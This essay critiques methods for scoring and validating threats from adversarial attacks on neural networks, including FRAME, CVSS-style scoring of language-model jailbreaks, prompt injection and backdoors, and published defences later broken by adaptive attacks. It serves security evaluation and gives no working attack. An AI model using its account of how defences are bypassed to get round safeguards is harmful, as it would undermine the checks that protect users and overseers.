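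The attacks ranked differently on the cars than in the original papers, so borrowing published success rates can distort the ranking as well as the scores. If every rate were too high by the same factor, the ranking would mostly stay the same. Multiplying the rates by feasibility also assumes that they were measured among attackers who already had the necessary access. If the published attack had to get past checks on its inputs, FRAME counts those checks twice.

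The extension for defences is a clearer case of double counting. To show the effect of adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old risk score by the attack's success rate after training, but the old score already includes the success rate before training. In their example, a score of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30% give 1.8. If the old rate was 60%, training halved it, and the score should fall only to 3.0.

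The error could change what the owner does. In one test application, a program that scores product reviews, this calculation lowered the top-ranked evasion attack's score from 5.984 to 1.795, putting it below two attacks that slow the program down and one that copies the model. If the old success rate were 60%, the corrected score would be 2.99, and the evasion attack would still rank first, just ahead of a slowdown attack at 2.849.

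### Who judged FRAME's rankings

Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six real systems: the review scorer, an email malware filter, a program that directs traffic in a mobile network, an image-ranking program for an online shop, a satellite communication system and a classifier of product relevance. People who worked on each system answered the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed that the attacks ranked highest were the greatest risks. Three experts in adversarial attacks also discussed each ranking and filled in a joint form.

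Both groups mostly agreed with FRAME. The experts gave its rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy, with 8 for the image ranker and 10 for the mobile network. They rated individual attacks in the top five at an average of 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance. They also said the questionnaire should ask about the number of queries, which it had left out, since monitoring can expose an attacker who sends many.

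This is encouraging but weak evidence. The system owners were judging a result built from their own answers, and the experts saw the ranking before giving an opinion, which probably made them more likely to find reasons for it. The experts also completed the form together, so there are no separate ratings to show how closely they agreed with each other. The evaluation also didn't include running any of the attacks, comparing the ranking with another method's or having a second person answer the questionnaire for the same system.

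A much simpler method might have done nearly as well as FRAME, which ranked label-only evasion first in at least four of the six systems. The actors chosen for those systems could all submit inputs and see the resulting decisions, so a rule that always ranked this attack first for such actors would have given the same top-ranked attack.

The scores also look more precise than they are. FRAME scored label-only evasion at 7.48 for both the email filter and the image ranker, and one model-copying attack at 2.682 for both the image ranker and the review scorer. Identical scores for such different systems suggest that the third digit carries little information about any of them.

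### General scoring systems

Security teams have several systems for deciding which ordinary software flaws to fix first. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested four of them on attacks against large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

| System | What the assessor rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How the attacker reaches the system, the difficulty, the privileges and user actions needed, the scope, and the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | A score from 0 to 10 |
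| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability | The average of five ratings |
| OWASP Risk Rating | The attackers, the weakness, the technical impact and the business impact | Likelihood times impact, and a label such as "High" |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | For a supplier: known exploitation, usefulness to the attacker, technical impact and effect on public safety | "Defer", "Scheduled", "Out-of-cycle" or "Immediate" |

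The base ratings listed in Google Cloud's *CVSS* include none specific to injuries. A misread stop sign would count as a loss of integrity, just as a misread product photograph would. SSVC looks better suited to the car because a supplier using it has to consider public safety and then decide on urgency.

The OWASP Risk Rating comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Its formulas are

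$$\text{likelihood}=\frac{\text{attackers}+\text{weakness}}{2},\qquad \text{impact}=\frac{\text{technical}+\text{business}}{2}$$

Each term on the right is an average of three or four ratings. Unlike FRAME, this system includes the motivation and number of potential attackers. For one attack that uses pictures to make a language model break its rules, Mansour Bahar and Wazan's ratings give a likelihood of 5.63 and an impact of 4.96. The product is 27.9, which they divide by ten and publish as 2.8.

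The label comes from a separate grid in which likelihood and impact count as high at 6 or above. In the published results, one attack scores 3.2 and is labelled "Medium", while another scores 2.8 and is labelled "High". By their printed ratings, both have a likelihood of 6.0 and a medium impact, so both should be "High". Rounding may explain the different labels, but a team that sorted its work by label would still deal with the lower-scoring attack first.

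### Fifty-six attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan suspected that the factors in these systems don't suit attacks on language models. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types:

- white-box jailbreaks, which use knowledge of the model to make it break its rules
- black-box jailbreaks, which do the same without that knowledge
- prompt injection, which hides instructions in the model's input
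- evasion
- model extraction
- inference about the training data
- poisoning, including backdoors

Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, rated every attack on every factor. The researchers reviewed the reasoning, questioned the models about apparent mistakes and averaged the three ratings. They then measured how much each factor varied within each type of attack. For numerical ratings they used the coefficient of variation, and for categories they used entropy:

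$$CV=\frac{\sigma}{\mu},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

σ is the standard deviation, μ the mean and *p_k* the share of attacks in category *k*. If all eight attacks fall into one category, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two, it is 1 bit.

They report minimal variation across attacks and conclude that many factors are inadequate, especially those with a fixed set of values, such as the factors in CVSS. The published jailbreak ratings show both sides of this:

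| | White-box jailbreaks | Black-box jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD scores | 5.8 to 7.8 | 6.6 to 7.8 |
| Coefficient of variation of those scores | 11% | 6% |
| CVSS scores | 6.9 to 8.5 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| Entropy of attack complexity in CVSS | 0.95 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Entropy of loss of availability in CVSS | 0 bits | 0 bits |

All 16 jailbreaks have the same CVSS values for the route of attack, loss of confidentiality and loss of availability, so these factors can't help rank them. But the white-box jailbreaks are split almost evenly between the two values for attack complexity, so the entropy of that factor is close to its maximum. SSVC also separated the white-box jailbreaks, marking six "Immediate" and two "Scheduled".

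A factor may still be suitable if its scores vary little. Eight published jailbreaks that all make a chatbot break its rules may well be about equally severe, and a good scoring system should then give them similar scores. A factor that is constant among jailbreaks may also help compare them with other threats. For instance, loss of availability could distinguish a jailbreak from an attack that shuts the chatbot down.

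The coefficient of variation also depends on the mean. The damage ratings for white-box jailbreaks have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a mean of 7.4, which gives a coefficient of 9%. The same standard deviation with a mean of 2 would give 35%. By this measure, damage ratings therefore appear less varied for severe attacks than for mild ones with the same standard deviation.

Averaging the raters reduces variation further. If σ_a is the standard deviation of the attacks' true ratings and σ_r that of each rater's independent errors, then

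$$\sigma_{\text{one rater}}=\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_r^2},\qquad \sigma_{\text{average of three}}=\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{3}}$$

With σ_a = 0.5 and σ_r = 1, averaging lowers the standard deviation by about a third, from 1.12 to 0.76. Averaging makes the ratings more accurate, but part of their low variation therefore comes from the scoring method.

Human review both reduced and increased variation in the ratings. After the researchers explained what discoverability meant, GPT-4o lowered one rating from 8 to 5, closer to the 6 that the other two models gave. When it gave two attacks identical ratings, the researchers asked for distinct ones, and a difference produced by that request is not evidence about the attacks.

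Some of the ratings contradict each other. PAIR, a black-box jailbreak, has a low loss of confidentiality and a high loss of integrity in the CVSS ratings, but scores 8 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity in the OWASP ratings. Four white-box jailbreaks have identical CVSS ratings, so a fixed formula would give them all the same score, but three score 7.5 and one scores 7.1. These problems come at least partly from the raters and the calculation, so new factors wouldn't necessarily remove them.

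### How accurate the language models were

Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their raters on nine software flaws with published ratings and reported that the results closely aligned. Their table supports this for CVSS, where the models matched the full set of ratings for seven of the nine flaws. For SSVC, the models matched 27 of 36 individual ratings but the full set for only one flaw.

Random guessing would match about 42% of the SSVC ratings, so 75% is a real improvement. But on technical impact, the models got six of nine right, no better than if they had answered "total" every time.

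The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as flaws that attackers no longer exploit. This could explain the two differences in the exploitation rating, but it is a less natural explanation for the other seven, which concern usefulness to the attacker, technical impact and public safety. One of the models' two CVSS errors is also large. They rated a flaw as requiring no privileges to exploit, while the published rating lists high privileges. With the other ratings unchanged, this raises the CVSS score from 7.2 to 9.8.

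CVSS ratings for old flaws have been public for years and may be in the language models' training data. New attacks have no published ratings, so the good match on CVSS probably overstates how well the models rate unfamiliar attacks.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan's better argument is about what the factors mean. CVSS describes technical damage to software, whereas a jailbreak changes what a model will write and may leave the software intact. That is a good reason to look for other factors, regardless of how the scores vary. To show that new factors work better, researchers would need attacks whose severity they had established in another way.

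### OWASP's proposal for AI

OWASP is developing a system of this kind, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). An earlier text, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, focuses on language models and cloud services. Later drafts address AI agents, which pursue goals with some independence. Ken Huang's post *Decoding the Future of AI Security* describes a version that supplements CVSS with ratings for autonomy, manipulation of the agent's goals and weaknesses in groups of agents. OWASP presented a draft at a conference in November 2025. According to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), AIVSS also accounts for unpredictable behaviour, tool use and identities that change over time, and version 1.0 was due in 2026.

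*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a page from May 2026, describes the system as version 0.8 and in community review. It lists validation of the weights for the added factors as unfinished work. Until the weights are validated, an assessor can use the factors as a checklist but has little reason to trust small differences between scores.

The traffic-sign classifier only labels pictures. It has no goals to manipulate or tools to misuse, so the new factors would add little to an assessment of it. They could matter more for the whole car, which acts on the labels without waiting for human approval.

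Scoring methods built on CVSS also inherit limits on the arithmetic they can do. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the guide to an independent scoring tool, warns that CVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not distances. The step from 2 to 5 needn't be as large as the step from 4 to 7. The tool therefore sorts and groups systems instead of adding or multiplying their scores.

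When attacks are ranked by averaging ordinal ratings, changing the numbers assigned to the rating levels can reverse the ranking. Suppose one attack has ratings of 5 and 5, and another has 2 and 9. The second has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If the designers had called the top rating 7 instead of 9, the order of the ratings would be the same, but the second attack's average would fall to 4.5. DREAD averages its ratings and FRAME multiplies them, so both depend on the numbers chosen for the levels.

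Amounts of money don't have this problem. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from ranges of attack likelihood and impact, to produce a distribution of possible losses instead of a single score. In an invented example, stickers cost the carmaker €20,000 every year, while a poisoned dataset has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a €20 million recall. The expected loss is €20,000 a year in both cases, but only the recall could bankrupt a small company, and the distribution would show that. The simulation still needs a likelihood for each attack, and the record of real attacks on neural networks is too short for anyone to estimate these likelihoods with much confidence.

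## Testing whether a framework works

An assessor who ranks threats with FRAME or plans tests by the five stages relies on the framework as well as on the measurements. Validation has to show that this reliance is justified, and it involves five requirements, each with its own test:

1. Assessors who apply the framework separately to the same attack get the same answer.
2. The categories have a place for every known attack within the framework's scope, including attacks published after it.
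3. The ratings hold up when somebody tries a better attack.
4. The scores are higher for attacks that later succeed or do harm.
5. People who use the framework make better decisions than people who don't.

A framework can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. It can easily cover every attack by including an "other" category, and assessors can agree perfectly because they all make the same mistake. But disagreement limits accuracy. If two assessors disagree on 30% of attacks and each attack has one right answer, at least one assessor is wrong on each of those attacks, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%.

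A carmaker paying for an assessment cares most about making better decisions. Zhou and colleagues hoped that a standard would make assessments faster and more accurate, but they report no test of whether it does. They observe that existing attacks fit "neatly" into their five stages, though they did the fitting themselves.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors sort 100 attacks into the four stages that contain attacks in the table by Zhou and colleagues, and they agree on 70 of them (invented figures). Some of this agreement is luck. If each assessor puts a quarter of the attacks into each stage, they would agree on about 25% even if they assigned the attacks at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

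$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.70-0.25}{1-0.25}=0.60$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 100 attacks, the 95% margin of error is about 0.12, so the true value probably lies between 0.48 and 0.72.

The expected agreement depends on how often each assessor uses each category:

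$$p_e=\sum_k a_k b_k$$

The two assessors put shares *a_k* and *b_k* of the attacks into category *k*. In the table by Zhou and colleagues, nearly half of the 56 entries are in post-crafting and only 3 are in the last stage. If both assessors used the stages in those proportions, chance agreement would be 34%, and the same 70% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.54.

A small set of real ratings shows why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared their language models' ratings with published ones for nine software flaws. On technical impact, which is either "partial" or "total", the two sets matched for six flaws. Six of the published ratings were "total", but only three of the models' were, so chance agreement is 44% and kappa is 0.40. Answering "total" every time would also have matched six, but with a kappa of zero. Nine flaws are far too few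 to estimate the models' kappa precisely, since the margin of error is more than 0.5.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan used language models as raters partly because human judgement could introduce bias. This may be a reasonable way to get scores quickly, but it can't show whether two security teams would give the same attack similar scores.

### How consistently people score software flaws

CVSS is a useful comparison because its users have detailed instructions and an online calculator. According to its documentation, scores should not depend on who does the scoring. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested this in an online survey of 196 CVSS users. The researchers chose the flaws for the survey after reviewing earlier work and asking three experienced evaluators where scores might differ.

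The users rated three factors inconsistently: where the attacker has to be, whether someone other than the attacker has to do something for the attack to work, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. They disagreed when rating some of the most common kinds of flaw, including out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes data outside the memory reserved for it, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in a visitor's browser.

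These disagreements can change what a company fixes first. For example, two assessors might score the same cross-site scripting flaw, which an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account and which exposes and alters a little data. Under CVSS version 3.1, the flaw scores 5.4 ("medium") if the assessor decides that the visitor has to click something and the damage stays within the website. It scores 7.2 ("high") if the assessor decides that no click is needed and the damage reaches the browser.

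*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* also covered weaknesses that do no harm by themselves, such as a server that reveals its software version. Users scored these inconsistently too, and some questioned in their comments whether CVSS suited such cases. Neural networks raise a similar problem. Nearly every undefended image classifier has adversarial examples, so one assessor might record a flaw in every one, while another might wait for a practical attack before recording any.

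The survey deliberately used cases that seemed likely to cause trouble, so it can't show how inconsistent CVSS scores are in general. The users also reported that an evaluation involves about ten people on average, and discussion among them could remove some of the differences in scores. But they put the average assessment time at about five minutes, which leaves little time for discussion.

Frameworks for adversarial attacks probably face at least as much disagreement, since most have vaguer definitions and fewer worked examples. For stickers on a stop sign, all three disputed factors are hard to rate. The attacker has to be at the junction once but can then leave. The driver does nothing unusual, but the attack needs someone to drive past. The damage spreads beyond the classifier, but whether it spreads beyond the "component" depends on whether that means the classifier or the car. A framework's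 designers should publish a kappa for each factor as well as for the final score, to show which definitions need rewriting.

### Defence ratings checked against published attacks

Zhou and colleagues rate defences as strong, moderate or weak. These ratings are easier to check than most because other researchers have attacked many of the same defences. The article includes all nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 and rates eight of them.

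| Defence | Rating | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | Strong | 47% |
| Thermometer encoding, listed as "discretization" | Strong | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training |
| Defense-GAN | Strong | 55%, on handwritten digits |
| Cascade adversarial training | Moderate | 15%, at about half the usual budget |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | Moderate | 0% |
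| PixelDefend | Weak | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | Weak | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Weak | 5% |

The rating for thermometer encoding is the clearest mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such an encoding is easy to break on its own, so "strong" presumably refers to the combination with adversarial training. But that combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. Zhou and colleagues also cite the combination's 94.77% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as evidence that attacks on that dataset are easy to defend against. That figure comes from the defence's designers, whose claim of 80% on CIFAR-10 fell to 30%. Athalye and colleagues did not test SVHN, so the true figure is unknown, but there is little reason to trust 94.77%.

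Defense-GAN is a less clear case because the attack succeeded on only 45% of pictures. Athalye and colleagues found that the network that generates its replacement pictures can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect search for the closest replacement would leave unchanged. They conclude that the defence has 0% accuracy in principle, and that its remaining robustness comes from imperfections in the search. Improving the search could therefore weaken the defence. The designers had also claimed robustness only on simple datasets, not on CIFAR-10, so it is at best premature to call the defence strong.

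The third disputed rating is for analysis by synthesis, which classifies a picture by how well a model of each label can reproduce it. Neither of the two studies of broken defences tested this method, so the rating stands for now. Tramèr and colleagues did break another classifier that works by modelling how pictures arise, and they left readers to find out whether the same attacks work on others, such as analysis by synthesis. The two methods differ enough that breaking one doesn't show the other is broken, but it is a reason to test it.

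Zhou and colleagues revised their article in May 2022, about four years after the 2018 results, but cite neither study of broken defences. Their ratings were therefore out of date on publication. The omission also affects defences that they describe but do not rate. They write that five image transformations, such as compression, "surprisingly" defend against existing attacks, although Athalye and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest of them. They also recommend checking the continuity of speech over time, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed with changes barely larger than those needed to fool an undefended system.

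The ratings still have some value. The three defences rated "strong" have the three highest accuracies in the table, if thermometer encoding is counted in combination with adversarial training. Random ratings would have a 1 in 56 chance of producing this result. The comparison is rough, because the datasets and budgets differ and handwritten digits are much easier to defend. Two of the top three owe their accuracy to adversarial training, so an assessor could have done about as well by checking whether a defence included it.

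The definition of "strong" is also too loose to test properly. It doesn't specify how much accuracy must remain under attack, so it's unclear whether 47% would qualify. Readers could tell if a rating was wrong if it had a threshold, such as "at least 40% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 after an adaptive attack".

### Three accuracies for one defence

Zhou and colleagues report ImageNet results in which random resizing and padding raised accuracy under the C&W attack from 0% to 96.9%. The designers of this defence had tested it against three kinds of attack: one on the undefended network, one that assumed a single fixed resizing pattern, and one that used a small collection of patterns. The third was the strongest and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger range of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced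 accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

So the same defence has an accuracy of 96.9%, 32.8% or 0%, depending on how much the attacker takes account of it. The 96.9% is not evidence of robustness to an informed attacker. One sign of this in the table is that the defended network kept only 65.1% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack that should do less damage than a long search such as C&W.

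The "weak" rating that Zhou and colleagues gave this defence fits the 0% result much better than the 96.9% result. They conclude from results like these that a defence's effect varies greatly between attacks and that engineers should combine several defences, and they say this helped inspire them to arrange the methods in stages. In this table, however, much of the variation comes from using attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

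Evidence on combining defences is less encouraging. Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend, a Stage 3 defence, in front of an adversarially trained network, a Stage 2 defence, and found no gain over adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues report that many defences combined with adversarial training end up less robust than adversarial training by itself, because their designers trained them against too weak an attack. Some combinations may still help, but the fact that two defences belong to different stages is no evidence that combining them will help.

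### Wrong ratings and wrong stages

Thermometer encoding would stay in Stage 2 even if Zhou and colleagues changed its rating from "strong" to "weak", so an assessor could keep using the stages as before. A wrong rating is a reason to correct the table and date its entries, not to abandon the stages. Accurate ratings would not show that the stages are useful, either.

The placement of the defences is better evidence about the stages. Randomly resizing and padding a picture is a Stage 3 defence, but cropping and rescaling one is among the five transformations that Zhou and colleagues discuss in Stage 4, with defences for particular applications. Another of the five is storing colours with fewer levels, yet thermometer encoding, which also divides colours into levels, is in Stage 2. Someone could defend each decision separately, but an independent coder would probably not make the same ones.

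Athalye and colleagues sort defences by what makes the gradient useless: a step without a usable gradient, random numbers, or a very long computation. Both of the resizing defences fall under randomness, and the same kind of attack defeats both. An assessor who knows a defence's category therefore knows which kind of attack to try next. The five stages don't help assessors choose an attack, since Stage 3 contains defences that need different attacks, and the same attack can work on defences from several stages. This comparison is a little unfair, because the stages serve a wider purpose. But any set of categories should help its users predict or decide something, and its designers should say what that is.

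### Forecasts that can be wrong

For ordinary software, security teams already have scores they can compare with later events. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams that also maintains CVSS, updates the estimates daily. Security companies' sensors then record which flaws attackers tried to exploit.

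One way to judge such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw and the outcome, which is 1 if they try and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. In an invented example, attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws in a month. A forecaster who gives every flaw a 5% chance is right on average and scores 0.048, but can't tell anyone which flaws to fix. A second forecaster gives 100 flaws a 40% chance and the rest about 1%. If attackers exploit 40 of the 100 and 10 of the other 900, this forecaster scores 0.034. Fixing only those 100 flaws would have prevented 80% of the exploitation with a tenth of the work of fixing all 1,000.

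EPSS does not estimate harm, and its sensors miss some attacks. But its forecasts can be publicly shown to be wrong, unlike a FRAME score that experts approved after seeing it.

Attacks on neural networks are much harder to forecast in this way. Software flaws have identification numbers, and tens of thousands of new ones appear every year. An attack such as PGD works on almost any undefended network, so it isn't clear whether a forecast should be about the method, the network or the product that contains it.

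There are also too few recorded incidents to test a framework's predictions well. Suppose one framework predicts that 1% of 200 deployed classifiers will suffer a successful attack this year, and another predicts 3%. The expected numbers are two and six. If three attacks occur, that result is only about twice as likely under the first framework as under the second, which is hardly enough to choose between them. A carmaker with one classifier would need far longer to collect even this much evidence.

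Selective reporting is a worse problem than a shortage of reports, because collecting more reports does not remove it. Suppose 40 evasion attacks and 6 poisoning attacks occur in a year, but victims notice and report only 5% of the evasions and half the poisonings. A public database would then contain two evasions and three poisonings, and a framework that correctly ranked evasion first would appear to be wrong. Similarly, if a high score persuades companies to block an attack, the attack will appear less often in the record and the score will look too high.

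Assessors can avoid some of these problems by forecasting the results of a test instead. Before a red team attacks a car, the assessor writes down the probability that each planned attack will succeed, and the red team works without seeing the forecasts. The outcome of every attempt is then known, including the failed attempts that incident databases leave out. This tests only forecasts of whether an attack will succeed once somebody tries it, not forecasts of how many attackers there will be.

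### A study of the five stages

The scheme by Zhou and colleagues would be a good subject for a validation study because its definitions have been fixed since 2022. Researchers could first list every paper on attacks against neural networks from a few named conferences since 2023, then draw 100 at random so that they could not choose attacks that fit the scheme. Coders who had no part in designing the scheme would then assign each attack to a stage, each working alone with the published definitions. They could also answer "no stage fits" or "several stages fit".

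The next part would be an experiment with assessors. The researchers would build several image classifiers with eight hidden weaknesses between them, such as a backdoor, a masked gradient and a failure under printed stickers. Because they planted the weaknesses, they would know the right answers, as in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. They would divide the assessors at random into two groups with equal time and computing power. One group would get the attacks and defences arranged in stages. The comparison group would get the same methods in alphabetical order, because assessors would probably do better with any list of attacks than with none.

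The number of assessors needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ between the groups at the usual 5% significance level, if individual results have a standard deviation of σ. For example, detecting a gain of 1.2 weaknesses out of eight with a standard deviation of 2 (both figures are invented) takes 44 assessors per group. Finding 88 skilled people would be expensive. Students would be cheaper, but a framework that helps a beginner remember to check for transfer attacks may not help an expert. Giving each assessor both versions would require fewer people, but assessors who saw the stages in the first round would still remember them in the second.

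All the assessors would also forecast which attacks would succeed against each classifier before a separate team ran them. The researchers would publish the measures and pass marks before collecting any data. Otherwise, they could try 20 measures and report whichever favoured the stages. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 64% even if the stages had no effect.

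| Measure | Result that would count against the stages |
|---|---|
| Kappa between coders | The whole 95% range lies below 0.60 |
| Attacks with no stage or several | More than 20 of 100 |
| Hidden weaknesses found | No more than in the comparison group |
| Time taken | No less, if both groups find equally many weaknesses |
| Brier score of the forecasts | No better than in the comparison group |

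These pass marks are judgements, and another team could reasonably choose stricter ones. Low agreement between coders might come from poor definitions, which the designers could rewrite. If coders agreed but the assessors found no more weaknesses, the stages could still serve as a shared vocabulary, though not as a better way to assess a network. With 44 assessors in each group, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.8 weaknesses, so it would be fairly strong evidence against a gain of one or more.

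The hidden backdoor would be especially informative because none of the five stages covers poisoning. If assessors who used the stages overlooked it more often than the comparison group, the framework would have made them worse at finding a serious threat. Zhou and colleagues could reply that they built the stages mainly around evasion. The researchers should therefore decide before the study whether to count backdoors, and report the result for them separately.
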